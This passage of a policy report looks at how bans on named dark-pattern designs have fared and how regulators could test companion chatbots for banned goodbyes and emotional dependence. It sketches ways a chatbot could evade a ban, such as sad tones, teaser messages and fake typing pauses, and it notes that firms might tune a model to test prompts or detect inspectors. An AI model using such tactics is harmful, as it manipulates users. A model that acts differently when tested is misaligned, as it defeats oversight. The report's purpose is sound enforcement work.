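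Later that month the Garante agreed to lift the ban if Luka met six conditions, such as imposing a wait, which Luka set at 24 hours, before someone who had failed the age check could try another birth date. In April 2025, 26 months after the ban, the Garante fined Luka €5 million for failing to identify a legal basis for using people's data, providing an inadequate privacy notice and having no age checks in February 2023. None of these findings concerned what Replika said to its users or whether they had become dependent on it. The age checks were still deficient. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a user could enter a false adult age and then edit it in the profile without any further check.

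Luka has challenged the fine, and the Garante's *AI* (2025), which announced the penalty, notes the pending case. In March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the Garante's other large fine on a chatbot company, a €15 million penalty against OpenAI. ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority’s Order* (2026) explains that the court decided on a question of jurisdiction and did not examine the alleged violations.

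By then OpenAI had already changed ChatGPT. Within weeks of a temporary Italian ban in 2023, it published a privacy notice, let people opt out of having their data used for training and introduced an age check. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the Garante, Italy's data protection regulator, with forcing these changes, but notes that such interventions set no precedent for other companies. The Garante could act quickly because it had the power to stop a company from using data before anyone had proved a breach. A regulator with a general duty about emotional dependence but no such power would have to prove its case while the chatbot stayed online.

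## How bans on named designs have held up, and how firms got around them

Regulators have also tried banning particular designs by name. Four sets of such rules show how companies responded: European rules on cookie banners, Belgium's ban on loot boxes in video games, the American click-to-cancel rule, and the lists of forbidden sales practices in the EU, India and South Korea.

A ban can fail if regulators do not enforce it or a court strikes it down. Companies may also replace the banned design with another that has the same effect, or argue that the ban does not cover their kind of product.

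### Cookie banners

Cookies are small files that websites store in a visitor's browser, often to track people for advertising. EU law requires consent for this tracking, and the GDPR has set a strict test for consent since 2018. On many early cookie banners the consent box was already ticked, so visitors could agree without choosing to. In October 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the *Planet49* case that a pre-ticked box does not count as consent.

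That ban has held up well. Two studies from 2019 found preselected options on 46.5% and 56.2% of the banners they examined. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR*, found them on 1.3% of banners on EU websites in December 2024. The studies sampled different websites, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

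Many websites still made it hard to refuse cookies by putting an "accept" button on the banner and hiding the refusal in a settings page. In October 2020 France's data protection authority, the CNIL, issued guidelines saying that refusing must be as easy as accepting, and gave websites until the end of March 2021 to comply. In May 2021 it ordered about 20 organisations to change their banners within a month or face fines of up to 2% of turnover. All of them complied, according to IAPP's *CNIL reports organizations brought into compliance on cookies*. In July it sent orders to about 40 more. CNIL's *Refusing cookies should be as easy as accepting them* (2021) reports that soon after the September deadline, 30 had complied, four had asked for more time and four had not replied. In December it fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million.

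Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026), in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, reloaded archived copies of 11,364 sites from 30 European countries and used software to find cookie banners and their buttons. Among the 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout, the share with both an accept and a reject button rose from 2.94% in 2018 to 30.66% in 2024. Grossman and colleagues, who labelled screenshots by hand, found both buttons on 60.6% of EU banners in late 2024. The two samples differ, and the software in the archive study found only about half of the banners that people found by hand, so the archive study is more useful for the trend than for the current level.

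In France, fines seem to have increased compliance more than guidance did. Dimova and colleagues found no jump in compliance when the CNIL published its recommendation or when the grace period ended. After the fines on Google and Facebook, 16% more French sites were compliant by March 2022, and another 22% by September.

Results elsewhere varied widely. By 2024, 61% of the Danish banners in the study had a reject button, compared with 14% in Lithuania, where the researchers found no cookie cases. Slovakia also had no recorded cases but reached 43%, perhaps because companies that changed their banners for other countries used the new ones there too. Across countries, compliance correlated moderately with the number of cases (0.42) and more strongly with published guidance (0.62). Active regulators tend to do both, so the two effects are hard to separate. One of the researchers also works at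 the CNIL.

Other websites kept to the rules but found new ways to get consent. Grossman and colleagues used a computer vision model to estimate how strongly each button on 894 compliant banners attracts the eye. The accept button stood out clearly from the others on 38% of the banners, and the reject button did so on 7.6%. Designers made the accept button stand out with colour, size and position, or by turning the refusal into a plain link. A simpler test that looked only for highlighted buttons would have found the problem on 27% of all 894 banners, so a ban on highlighted accept buttons would have missed more than a quarter of the manipulative ones.

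Paywalls, which make visitors either accept tracking or pay, also spread. An earlier study had found them on 0.7% of websites, but Grossman and colleagues found them on 6.3% of EU sites and on none outside the EU. Compliant banners were also more likely to have a prominent accept button on EU sites than on other sites (42.4% versus 28.6%), which suggests that strict rules encourage firms to replace banned designs with ones that are still allowed. Some companies complied only where they expected someone to check. Of 1,003 EU websites, 139 showed American visitors a different banner or no banner, although the GDPR protects those visitors too.

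A website can also have the right buttons but fail to act on what users choose. *Johnny Can't Revoke Consent Either* (2024) reports that on most of the popular websites tested, withdrawing consent did not reduce the number of advertising and analytics cookies.

Even so, the rules seem to have reduced tracking. CNIL's *Evolution of practices on the Web regarding cookies* (2023) reports that, among the 1,000 most popular websites in France, the share that set more than six third-party cookies before the visitor made any choice fell from 24% in January 2021 to 12% in August 2022. The CNIL was evaluating its own work, but it measured how much tracking took place, which counting buttons cannot show.

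### Loot boxes in Belgium

A loot box is a virtual container in a video game that players open without knowing what is inside. In 2018 the Belgian Gaming Commission effectively banned paid loot boxes by concluding that they are gambling under existing law. It told companies to remove them and threatened to prosecute those that sold them without a gambling licence.

Several well-known companies obeyed Belgium's loot box ban. According to MCV's *Belgium isn’t enforcing loot box ban, claims research study*, Nintendo, EA, Valve and Psyonix stopped selling loot boxes there, and Activision Blizzard did not release its game Diablo Immortal there.

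Most other companies kept selling loot boxes in Belgium. Leon Xiao, who studies loot box regulation, checked the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games there in the first half of 2022 and found that 82 still sold loot boxes for real money (Xiao, 2023, *The Belgian ‘ban’ on loot boxes did NOT work*). An earlier count in Britain, which had no such ban, found them in 77 of the top 100. The Belgian justice minister accepted Xiao's results.

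Users could also get around the restrictions of companies that had complied with Belgium's loot box ban. Peer Community in Registered Reports' *Loot boxes remain prevalent in Belgium despite their “ban”* notes that Xiao reached various British loot boxes from Belgium.

Belgium's loot box ban may have made some things worse. Xiao argues that it gives parents a false sense of security and lets companies that break the law take customers from those that obey it. A parent who has heard of the ban may stop checking a child's games for loot boxes, although four out of five popular games still have them.

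Later attempts to enforce the ban through other routes have not resolved the matter. *Video games with illegal loot boxes are widely advertised on social media* reports that in 2025 a Belgian court asked the EU's Court of Justice for a ruling in a case against Apple, but that the parties settled.

A company can escape a ban by disputing what its product is, as EA did in the Netherlands. The Dutch gambling regulator fined EA for selling packs of random players in its FIFA football games. In 2022 the country's highest administrative court overturned the fine, finding that the packs were part of a larger game of skill and not a separate game of chance.

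Self-regulation has not done better. The British games industry wrote its own rules on loot boxes, which took effect in July 2024. A check of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games found that, of those with loot boxes, only 23.5% disclosed them and none asked for explicit parental consent before a child could buy them.

### Click-to-cancel

In October 2024, the FTC adopted its click-to-cancel rule for subscriptions that continue until the customer cancels. Complaints about such charges had risen from 42 a day in 2021 to nearly 70, according to *Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026). The rule required sellers to disclose the terms next to the place where customers agreed to them, get separate consent to the recurring charge, and make cancelling at least as easy as signing up.

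The rule replaced one from 1973 that covered only one type of plan, in which sellers such as book clubs announced the next item and sent it with a bill unless the member declined in time. Most subscriptions today work differently, often through automatic renewals and free trials that turn into paid plans. The older type has almost disappeared. The FTC estimates in its *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026) that only 25 sellers still fell under the 1973 rule in 2024.

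The new rule never took effect because the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck it down in *Custom Communications, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* on 8 July 2025, six days before companies had to comply. The law requires the FTC to publish an early analysis of costs, benefits and alternatives if a rule will affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. The FTC first estimated a smaller effect, but an administrative judge disagreed, pointing out that about 106,000 businesses offered such subscriptions. With that many businesses, the cost reaches $100 million if each spends about $943. The FTC went ahead without the early analysis, arguing that even its lowest estimate of the benefits was seven times its highest estimate of the costs. The court held that businesses had lost a real chance to argue for a less burdensome rule.

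The decision did not find that click-to-cancel was a bad idea or beyond the FTC's power. The agency's two Republican commissioners voted against the rule in 2024, but the Republican-led commission later defended it in court, as Covington's *Eighth Circuit Vacates FTC Negative Option Rule* (2025) notes. In March 2026 the FTC started again by asking for public comments. According to Covington's *FTC Launches New Rulemaking on the Negative Option Rule* (2026), it may then propose a rule or do nothing.

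Other authorities have filled some of the gap. About 30 American states have their own versions, according to Dreyer and Slawe (2026), in *New York City’s Click-to-Cancel Rule*. New York City proposed its rule in April 2026 and began enforcing it on 1 October, whereas the FTC had begun its own attempt in 2019. State law lets some businesses offer a telephone number for cancelling, but the city rule removes that option, according to Loeb & Loeb's *NYC's New Click‑to‑Cancel Rule* (2026).

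The FTC kept using the broader 2010 law after losing its rule, and reached the Amazon settlement under it two months later. On 2 October 2026 it sued a contact lens retailer under the same law, partly for failing to explain how customers could cancel, according to the *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (October 13, 2026)* (2026).

### Lists of banned practices in the EU, India and South Korea

The EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices combines its general clause with a blacklist of practices that are always unlawful. The blacklist began with 31 items, and lawmakers have added more since. Some of the banned practices resemble a chatbot's pleading. For example, a salesperson may not ignore a customer's request to leave their home, or explicitly tell a customer that the trader's job or livelihood depends on the sale. But these items are narrow. The second covers only explicit statements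 about the trader's job or livelihood, so it does not reach a salesperson who hints at hardship by showing photographs of hungry children, or a companion app that says it will be lonely if the user cancels.

Firms do not always obey even the clear items on the blacklist. One item forbids false claims that an offer is about to end. In January 2023, fifteen years after the blacklist took effect, the European Commission and national authorities reported fake countdown clocks in 42 of the 399 online shops they had checked. A shop can also keep pressuring buyers without breaking this rule by setting a real deadline and withdrawing the product when it passes.

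India's consumer protection authority issued a list of 13 dark patterns in November 2023. One of them, confirm shaming, is the use of words, sounds, video or any other means to create a sense of fear, shame, ridicule or guilt so that people buy something or keep a subscription. This definition would cover a chatbot's sad tone of voice as well as its words. But it applies only to purchases and subscriptions, so it probably would not stop a free chatbot from begging a user to keep talking.

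In 2024 India's advertising self-regulator and a design firm published a review of 53 leading apps and found dark patterns in 52 of them. The banned designs were still common, but the review did not compare the same apps before and after India's list of banned designs took effect, so it cannot show whether the list made a difference. In 2025 the consumer authority asked online platforms to audit themselves. That November, 26 of them declared that they had no dark patterns, but these declarations are weak evidence without an outside check.

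South Korea took a narrower approach. Its competition authority identified 19 types of dark pattern and concluded that existing law already covered 13. Since February 2025, the law has also banned the other six, including preselected options, obstacles to cancelling and repeated requests to change a choice. Companies may still repeat requests if users can choose not to see them for at least seven days. The rule is precise enough to follow easily, but it lets a company ask again once the seven days are over.

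A 2023 Korea Consumer Agency survey found 429 dark patterns across 38 shopping companies. This is a baseline for measuring the law's effect, though a repeat survey would also have to account for designs that companies invented afterwards.

### The most common failure is lack of enforcement

| How a ban fails | Where it happened | Possible chatbot equivalent (reasoning, not observation) |
|---|---|---|
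| Regulators do not enforce it | Loot boxes in Belgium, fake countdown clocks in the EU, cookie rules in some countries | Small companion apps keep pleading with users |
| A court strikes it down | The FTC's click-to-cancel rule | A court cancels a banned feature because officials added it improperly |
| Companies use an equivalent design | Prominent accept buttons and cookie paywalls | A teaser or a sad voice replaces "I miss you" |
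| Companies dispute what the product is | FIFA player packs in the Netherlands | A companion app calls itself interactive fiction |

Most of these bans failed because companies ignored them. Creative compliance, which the theory of regulation warns about, was most visible in cookie banners, where regulators had enforced the rules hardest. A company has little reason to redesign something it can safely leave as it is. In Belgium, for example, Xiao found that the old loot boxes were still on sale after the ban.

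Four sets of rules are too few to give reliable percentages, and researchers may be more likely to study bans that seem to have failed. Substitution is also harder to detect than open disobedience. A loot box for sale is easy to see, but Grossman and colleagues needed a computer vision model to find some of the manipulative banners.

### How a chatbot could get around a ban

None of these studies looked at companion apps, so applying their findings to chatbots is inference. Suppose a law bans chatbots from saying "I miss you" or otherwise expressing sadness when a user leaves.

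A voice chatbot could convey the same feeling through its tone, for example by saying "OK, good night" slowly, with a small sigh and a catch in its voice. The transcript would look harmless, so an investigator would have to listen to the recording and judge how it sounded. Two people are less likely to agree on that than on whether a banner has a reject button.

An app can also convey the message through timing instead of a forbidden sentence. After the user says goodbye, it could show the typing icon for half a minute without sending anything, or send a notification at the hour when the user normally goes to bed.

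User-created characters pose a different problem. On some apps, a user can write a short description of a character, such as a jealous boyfriend who hates being alone, and the model generates the dialogue. If the character begs the user to stay, the operator can say that the user asked for it. That may be true, and an adult may enjoy the story. But an operator could suggest clingy characters on its home page, or offer a description that the user only has to approve. The law would need to specify whether the ban depends on who wrote the description or on what the chatbot says.

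A design that replaces a banned one might work better than the original. Judging by the experiments of De Freitas and colleagues, a company that complied with a ban on pleas to stay by switching to teasers would keep its users more than twice as long as before. Experience with cookie banners gives no reason to expect that companies will choose a weaker substitute when a stronger one is legal.

A company could also rename its companion a wellness coach or a productivity assistant to seek the marketing exemption in New York's 2025 companion law. S9051B, the state's later ban on chatbot features for minors, makes this harder because its exemption does not depend on marketing. The Dutch FIFA case suggests that companies will still dispute the definition if enough money depends on it.

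The click-to-cancel ruling also matters for S9051B, which lets the attorney general add banned features. A court could strike down an addition if the attorney general skipped a required procedure, even if everyone agreed that the feature was harmful. A severability clause might not save the rest of such a rule. The FTC's click-to-cancel rule had one, but the Eighth Circuit struck down the whole rule because the procedural mistake affected all of it.

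Even without any of these tricks, a ban might turn out like Belgium's. Large companies such as OpenAI would probably remove the banned features because they have a lot to lose. Dozens of small apps, some run from abroad, might keep them and attract teenagers who miss the old behaviour. As in Belgium, companies that obeyed would then lose customers to companies that didn't, and parents who had heard about the law might check their children's phones less often.

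Some firms could comply only on the surface. A chatbot could offer a "forget this conversation" button that removes the text from the screen but keeps a summary for later chats, much as websites kept their advertising cookies after users withdrew consent. An investigator could test this by telling the chatbot something unusual, pressing the button and seeing whether the detail came up again.

Required notices may also lose their effect through repetition. Busch and Fletcher point out that Europe's cookie rules are widely thought to have caused choice fatigue, where people who see too many requests stop thinking about them. The CNIL doubts this because the share of French people who refused cookies was rising and reached 39% in June 2022. Users might still start closing a chatbot notice that appears every half hour without reading it.

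### The case for banning named designs

Despite these failures, bans have three practical advantages over broad duties, the most obvious of which is speed. The CNIL got about 20 organisations to change their banners within a month, and 30 more within roughly two. The FTC needed over four years to reach its settlement with Amazon. The comparison is uneven, because a button is easier to change than a subscription business, but the difference is still very large. From 2021 the CNIL made 125 online checks and issued 94 orders, which it closed once the websites had fixed the problem. Most of these cases needed no internal documents or expert evidence about consumers' behaviour.

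Checking also takes little effort when a design is easy to recognise. Grossman and colleagues asked three people, one of whom had no experience of research on cookie banners, to sort 200 websites into 17 types of banner. Their agreement was 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Outsiders can help too. In 2021 the privacy group noyb filed complaints about 500 websites that used the same banner supplier, and within a few months 42% of the sites had fixed the problem, according to Dimova and colleagues. Private groups could file similar complaints about a chatbot that fails to say it is a machine, but they would struggle to prove that a chatbot had made users dependent.

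Clear rules especially help small companies, which cannot afford extensive legal advice. The owner of a small website can understand "put a reject button next to the accept button" without a lawyer. The FTC has asked whether it should tailor its subscription rules to reduce costs for small businesses, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *FTC Seeks Public Feedback on Negative Option Plans* (2026).

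However, small companies often buy their cookie banners ready-made, and the supplier may not follow the rules. In 2024, 55% of websites using the banner tool Cookiebot had a reject button, compared with 13% of those using Cookies Consent. Dimova and colleagues found that suppliers did little to push their customers towards compliance, and recommend regulating the suppliers directly. Similarly, many companion apps run on a language model made by another company. If that model tends to produce pleading messages, a ban that applies only to the app leaves a small developer responsible for behaviour it may not know how to change.

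The ban on pre-ticked boxes suggests which chatbot bans are most likely to last. Anyone can check whether a box is ticked, which leaves little to argue about. A rule that a chatbot's memory, notifications or voice must be off until the user turns them on would be similarly easy to check. A ban on affectionate language would be harder to enforce, like a ban on making the accept button too attractive, because a company can vary the design endlessly and an inspector has to judge each version. But the experiments give stronger reasons to worry about how chatbots say goodbye than about memory or voice, so the rules that are easiest to enforce are not always the ones that would protect users most.

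## Testing whether a chatbot complies

Unlike a cookie banner, a chatbot may behave differently each time it is used. It may answer a user's goodbye with "good night" on Monday and with a plea to stay on Tuesday. An agency enforcing a list of banned features therefore has to hold many conversations with the chatbot and measure how often the banned behaviour appears. If the rule is an outcome standard, the agency has to study users over weeks, because a transcript cannot show whether the design made them dependent.

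### Testing for a banned goodbye

Suppose a law bans chatbots from using pleas and teasers after a user says goodbye. The inspector first writes grading instructions, with examples of replies that comply and replies that don't. "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" breaks the rule. "Sleep well, we can finish the quiz tomorrow" is harder to grade because it mentions something unfinished without asking the user to stay. Two graders then mark the same replies separately. Where they disagree, the inspector rewrites the instructions and tests them on new replies.

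Percentages can make agreement look better than it is. If two graders each find one plea in the same 100 replies, but not the same one, they agree on 98% of the replies but on neither plea. Researchers therefore use measures such as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) asked 37 raters to look for 13 human-like behaviours in 924 chatbot messages, with three raters for each message.

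| Behaviour | Average agreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming a personal history, such as a childhood | 87% | 0.62 |
| Claiming emotions | 71% | 0.31 |
| Validating the user's feelings or opinions | 70% | 0.27 |
| Showing empathy | 56% | 0.11 |
| Referring to a friendship or romance with the user | 96% | 0.10 |

Ibrahim and colleagues treat anything below 0.67 as poor, so even the best of these results is poor by their standard. The last row has high agreement and a very low alpha, probably because the behaviour was rare and raters mostly agreed that it was absent. New York's S9051B bans flattery and claims of human emotion, and the raters often disagreed about closely related behaviours. Trained staff with longer instructions might do better. If they don't, the agency will have learned before any lawsuit that the wording is too vague to enforce consistently.

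The inspector next scripts the conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues wrote 120 opening questions and adapted each to eight situations, from planning a trip to coping with burnout, which gave 960 conversations per chatbot. A second language model played the user for five exchanges. To test goodbyes, an inspector would also vary the user's mood, the length of the chat and the wording of the goodbye, since "gtg" may produce a different reply from "I really should sleep now".

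The number of conversations an inspector needs to test depends on how rare the behaviour is. If a banned plea appears in 1 of 200 conversations, the chance that 600 conversations contain none is 0.995^600, or about 5%. So 600 conversations give the inspector a 95% chance of seeing the plea at least once. As a rule of thumb, the inspector can divide three by the rate to estimate how many conversations a 95% chance requires. A plea that appears in 1 of 10,000 conversations would take about 30,000.

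Finding no pleas in 600 conversations suggests that the true rate is below about 1 in 200. The firm may still not comply, since a rate just under that could mean almost 5,000 pleas a day on an app where users say goodbye a million times a day. A single plea may violate a law like S9051B. If a law instead requires reasonable precautions, the inspector needs to measure the rate, which takes a much larger sample. Estimating a rate of 0.5% to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 19,000 conversations.

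Grading errors also change the result. In 600 conversations with a true rate of 1 in 200, the inspector can expect three real pleas. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of the harmless conversations would add about six false ones. A person should therefore check every flagged reply before the agency accuses anyone. Missed pleas are harder to correct. If the grader misses a fifth of them, the inspector needs about 750 conversations for the same 95% chance of finding at least one.

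### When a language model does the grading

Few agencies have the staff to read 19,000 conversations, so researchers have begun to use language models as graders. Ibrahim and colleagues used three models, each from a different company, and counted a behaviour as present when at least two detected it. The models' ratings matched human ratings about as often as human ratings matched each other, though the human raters often disagreed about empathy.

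The researchers then checked whether the test predicted how people see a chatbot. They asked 1,101 adults to talk for 10 to 20 minutes with a chatbot instructed to show either many or few of the behaviours. Participants rated the chatbot 4.00 out of 5 for human-likeness when it was instructed to show many of the behaviours, and 3.25 when it was instructed to show few. The test therefore tracks how human a chatbot seems, but the experiment did not measure whether anyone became attached to it.

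The length of the conversation mattered too. For nine of the 14 behaviours in the full test, at least half the cases first appeared after the opening exchange. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tested only single replies to 368 prompts. It sorted the replies into those that reinforced companionship, kept a boundary or did neither, and found that reinforcing replies were much more common in all the models tested. Such a test costs little to run, but it would miss a chatbot that becomes clingy after half an hour.

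*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) put more pressure on the chatbot. A language model played one of four users, such as a 58-year-old widower who starts with small talk, and expressed growing attachment over up to 12 exchanges. Depending on the conversation, the simulated user treated the chatbot as a person, a loved one, a substitute for human advice, or all three. Control conversations had no such escalation. The researchers ran 800 conversations with eight models, and two other language models scored every reply from 0, for keeping a boundary, to 3, for actively encouraging the attachment. Both gave a 3 for human-like claims when Google's Gemini 3 Flash told the widower "you are never 'gone' from my perspective".

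The two graders, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, ranked the eight chatbots in almost the same order, but Claude gave 52.4% of replies a 0 and GPT-5.2 only 8.9%. The worst chatbot scored about seven times as high as the best under Claude's grading and 2.4 times as high under GPT-5.2's. The graders' scores led to different conclusions in 10 of 24 comparisons between escalating and ordinary conversations, and in seven of these the effects went in opposite directions.

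This disagreement would be awkward in court, because an agency that set a maximum average score of 1 could find a chatbot in breach with one grader and within the law with the other. The ranking is safer to use, for example to choose which apps to investigate first. Before applying a pass mark, the agency would need to check the grader against a sample scored by people, which Singh and colleagues had not done. It should also use a model that it can store and rerun, because the company behind a commercial model can change or withdraw it, and may be under investigation itself.

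### Testing for emotional dependence

To test an outcome standard, an agency first needs a way to measure the outcome. Several questionnaires now measure emotional dependence on AI, and most score well on Cronbach's alpha, which shows how consistently people answer questions meant to measure the same thing. The maximum is 1, and researchers usually accept 0.7 or more. *Narcissistic traits and emotional dependence on large language models among adolescents* reports 0.95 for a five-question scale given to 1,622 adolescents. The emotional parts of two longer scales each scored about 0.88, according to *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* and *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model* (2026). *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) reports 0.80 for the separation anxiety section of a scale of emotional bonding with AI.

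A scale can produce consistent answers without measuring dependence. One question on the Spanish scale in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) asks whether the chatbot "helps me feel less alone when I need to talk to someone". A user who answers yes may be dependent or may only have benefited. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some measures may not distinguish emotional dependence from relying on a chatbot to get things done. The undergraduate scale has a better question for a legal test, which asks whether people have tried to cut down without lasting success.

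The scales also don't show where dependence begins. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* uses an eight-question scale with no clinical cut-off points, and *Artificial intelligence dependency in college students* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no agreement on which scale to use. People's own judgement may not match their scores. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, 74 of 290 young adults called themselves dependent, yet on average they disagreed with the statements in existing dependence scales. Few of them used chatbots for company, so the mismatch may be smaller for users of companion apps.

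Suppose the agency gets past this problem and counts people as dependent if they report both failed attempts to cut down and distress when they cannot use the chatbot. It still needs a comparison group. For Nora's chatbot, that could be users randomly given the version with a plain goodbye. A comparison with people who use no chatbot would instead test whether the product as a whole does harm.

The trial also needs a duration, and four weeks, as in the trial by MIT and OpenAI, may be too short for a dependence like Nora's, which took four months to develop. In that trial, Fang and colleagues found an average emotional dependence score of 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week. When nearly everyone starts near the bottom, few people will reach a high score in a short trial, whichever version they use.

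Finally, the agency has to decide how large an increase counts as a breach. Suppose 5% of users become dependent on the plain version and 6% on the existing one. With 1,000 people in each group, the agency would expect 50 and 60 dependent users, but chance alone typically changes that gap by about 10, so the agency could not tell whether the design or chance had caused it.

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and a test that would wrongly report one only 5% of the time if the designs were equally safe. Together these conditions require the expected gap to be about 2.8 times its typical chance variation. The number of people in each group is then:

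2.8² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.94) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 8,150

The two terms in brackets are the chance variation in the 5% and 6% groups, and 0.01 is the difference between the two groups' rates. Because the formula divides by the square of this difference, small effects need very large trials.

| Share of users who become dependent | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 5% against 10% | About 430 |
| 5% against 7% | About 2,200 |
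| 5% against 6% | About 8,150 |

An agency could save money by pursuing only designs that double the rate of dependence, but it would miss a lot of harm. On an app with a million users, an increase of one percentage point means 10,000 more dependent people. Comparing average scores takes fewer people than comparing rates of dependence. Given the spread of starting scores in Fang and colleagues' trial, a study with about 1,700 people per group could detect a difference of 0.07 points. But a judge might reasonably ask whether such a small difference on a questionnaire harmed anyone.

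### Who pays for the tests and who holds the data

If two people each spend two minutes grading each of the 600 goodbye conversations, the grading takes 40 hours and costs $800 at the $20 an hour that Ibrahim and colleagues paid their participants. The dependence trial needs 16,300 people. If each talks to the chatbot for five minutes a day for 28 days, paying them at the same rate costs about $760,000, almost a thousand times as much. If a fifth of recruits drop out, the agency has to recruit more than 20,000. These estimates leave out staff, software, questionnaires and the legal dispute that would follow.

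A small agency could run the goodbye test on dozens of apps every year but might be able to afford the dependence trial only once. By the time it had the results, the firm might have replaced the model. An outcome standard that relies on the agency's own trials would therefore protect few users.

The firm can run the comparison far more cheaply because it already has the users. Companies routinely give different versions of a product to different users and compare what they do (A/B testing). An app with a million users could fill both groups with fewer than 2% of them, and the firm could combine its logs with a short questionnaire. Because the firm benefits from finding nothing, the law should make it file the measure, the group sizes and the threshold with the agency before the test begins. Otherwise it could try several measures and report only the most flattering result.

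Most of the raw data should stay with the firm, because a government database of millions of intimate conversations would be a serious privacy risk. The agency needs the power to inspect a sample, check the firm's calculations and order a repeat of the test, and it should choose the outside auditor. The firm should have to keep the version of the model it tested, the hidden instructions and all the test conversations for a fixed period. These records would also help the firm under rules like those proposed in Colorado.

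### From a test result to a legal case

Agencies already use software to look for dark patterns, but they are cautious about the results. Rossi and Parkin (2026), in *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law*, interviewed nine people in the EU who work in or alongside enforcement. The interviewees' work begins with advice to businesses and broad sweeps of websites. They then pick out suspicious cases, gather more information, establish a violation, act on it and check whether the firm has really changed.

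The interviewees found automated tools most useful early on, for picking out suspicious cases. None thought a legal process could rely on tools alone. One recalled that a language model had found more possible dark patterns than the staff. But a tool had also wrongly flagged information as missing, and several interviewees were unsure whether a court would accept evidence from generative AI. Most of the academic tools that Rossi and Parkin reviewed do not record when they collected each item, which weakens their results as evidence. For a chatbot, the inspector should save the full conversation with its date and time, the app version, the account and its settings.

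The categories in a test also have to match the law. One official told Rossi and Parkin that the term "dark pattern" meant nothing in practice without a legal violation. A high benchmark score for "validation" would not show that a chatbot broke a ban on flattery. The inspector would have to rewrite the grading instructions in the words of the statute, then have a lawyer confirm each breach.

Gunawan, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging interdisciplinary methods for evidence collection in enforcement*, compared academic methods with the evidence in seven dark-pattern cases, four from the EU and three from the United States. In every case, officials or their lawyers examined the design and described what they saw, and none seems to have run an experiment on users. When France's CNIL acted against Facebook, it cited a published study in which hiding the reject button increased consent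 to cookies by about 23%. An agency could similarly cite De Freitas and colleagues' experiments on goodbyes and spend its own budget proving what a particular chatbot does.

The American cases also drew on evidence that no outside test could produce. The FTC used customer calls, staff emails and training materials against Vonage, a phone company that made it hard to cancel. Officials could use a firm's hidden instructions to its chatbot and user complaints in the same way. Gunawan and colleagues note that officials rarely explain how they examined a design, so others struggle to judge or repeat their work. They recommend involving academics in broad sweeps, where the legal demands are looser than in a case against one company. Outside researchers could rank chatbot apps, and officials could then build cases against the worst ones.

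### How a test can mislead

A test covers only the version of the chatbot that the inspector used. A firm can change the model or its hidden instructions overnight, and users may notice only that it seems a little colder. If that happens halfway through a four-week trial, the result combines data from two different products. A campaigner told Rossi and Parkin that a firm might restore an old design a year after an investigation. The agency should therefore repeat its goodbye test without warning, and the law could require firms to report changes that affect how the chatbot talks about relationships.

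Short tests can miss behaviour that develops slowly. Singh and colleagues stopped at 12 exchanges, but in one trial run of 36, an older version of xAI's Grok was calling the user "my beloved" by the end. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, people who called themselves dependent used chatbots several times a day, compared with several times a week for the others, but the length of their sessions did not clearly differ. Inspectors should therefore simulate users who return often as well as users who have long sessions. The same result casts some doubt on legally required reminders that appear only after hours of continuous use.

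Personalisation creates a similar gap. Nora's chatbot can draw on four months of her conversations, while an inspector's new account has no history. The inspector could keep test accounts running for months, each with its own history, or ask users to donate their records. But no test account will reproduce Nora's chatbot exactly, and users who donate may differ from those who don't. The most direct evidence would be a sample of real goodbyes from the firm's logs, with identifying details removed.

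Children are the hardest group to study. Singh and colleagues left them out, partly because graders might judge the same reply differently if the user were a child. A language model can simulate a 14-year-old user, which is enough to check for banned replies if the account passes the firm's age check, but it cannot show whether a chatbot makes children dependent. Researchers can give adolescents questionnaires, but few ethics boards would let them assign children to a chatbot they suspected of causing harm. A more acceptable trial would remove the suspect feature for a randomly chosen half of the teenagers who already use the app. It would not expose anyone to anything new, although it would still need ethical review and, for younger users, a parent's permission.

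Firms can also prepare for the test. Ibrahim et al. and Singh et al. published their materials so that others could repeat their work, but a developer could train a model on the same prompts and leave its behaviour elsewhere unchanged. Some firms may also try to detect inspectors. Rossi and Parkin report that businesses may block visits from government internet addresses, and Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. An agency can publish its method but keep changing the prompts, and it can test from ordinary phones and home connections. It can also compare its results with the firm's logs. If the logs contain pleas in 1 of 200 goodbyes, an inspector running 600 realistic tests would find none by chance only about 5% of the time. Finding none would give the agency good reason to ask whether the chatbot treats inspectors differently.

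## Combining a general duty with a list of banned features

An inspector can test for banned goodbye messages in a few weeks, but only for wording already on the list. A broad duty covers new wording, but proving a breach can take years. A law can contain both. The authority can then use the list against familiar designs and the duty against new ones, and add a new design to the list once its effect is clear.

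Since 2005, the European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has combined a general ban on unfair practices with a list of specific banned ones, though many online shops ignored even the clear items on the list. On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation called the Digital Fairness Act, which would connect the two parts more closely. The Commission's notice, *Making your online experience fairer* (2026), presents the Act as a way to tackle unfair commercial practices online. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text.

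### The parts of the proposal

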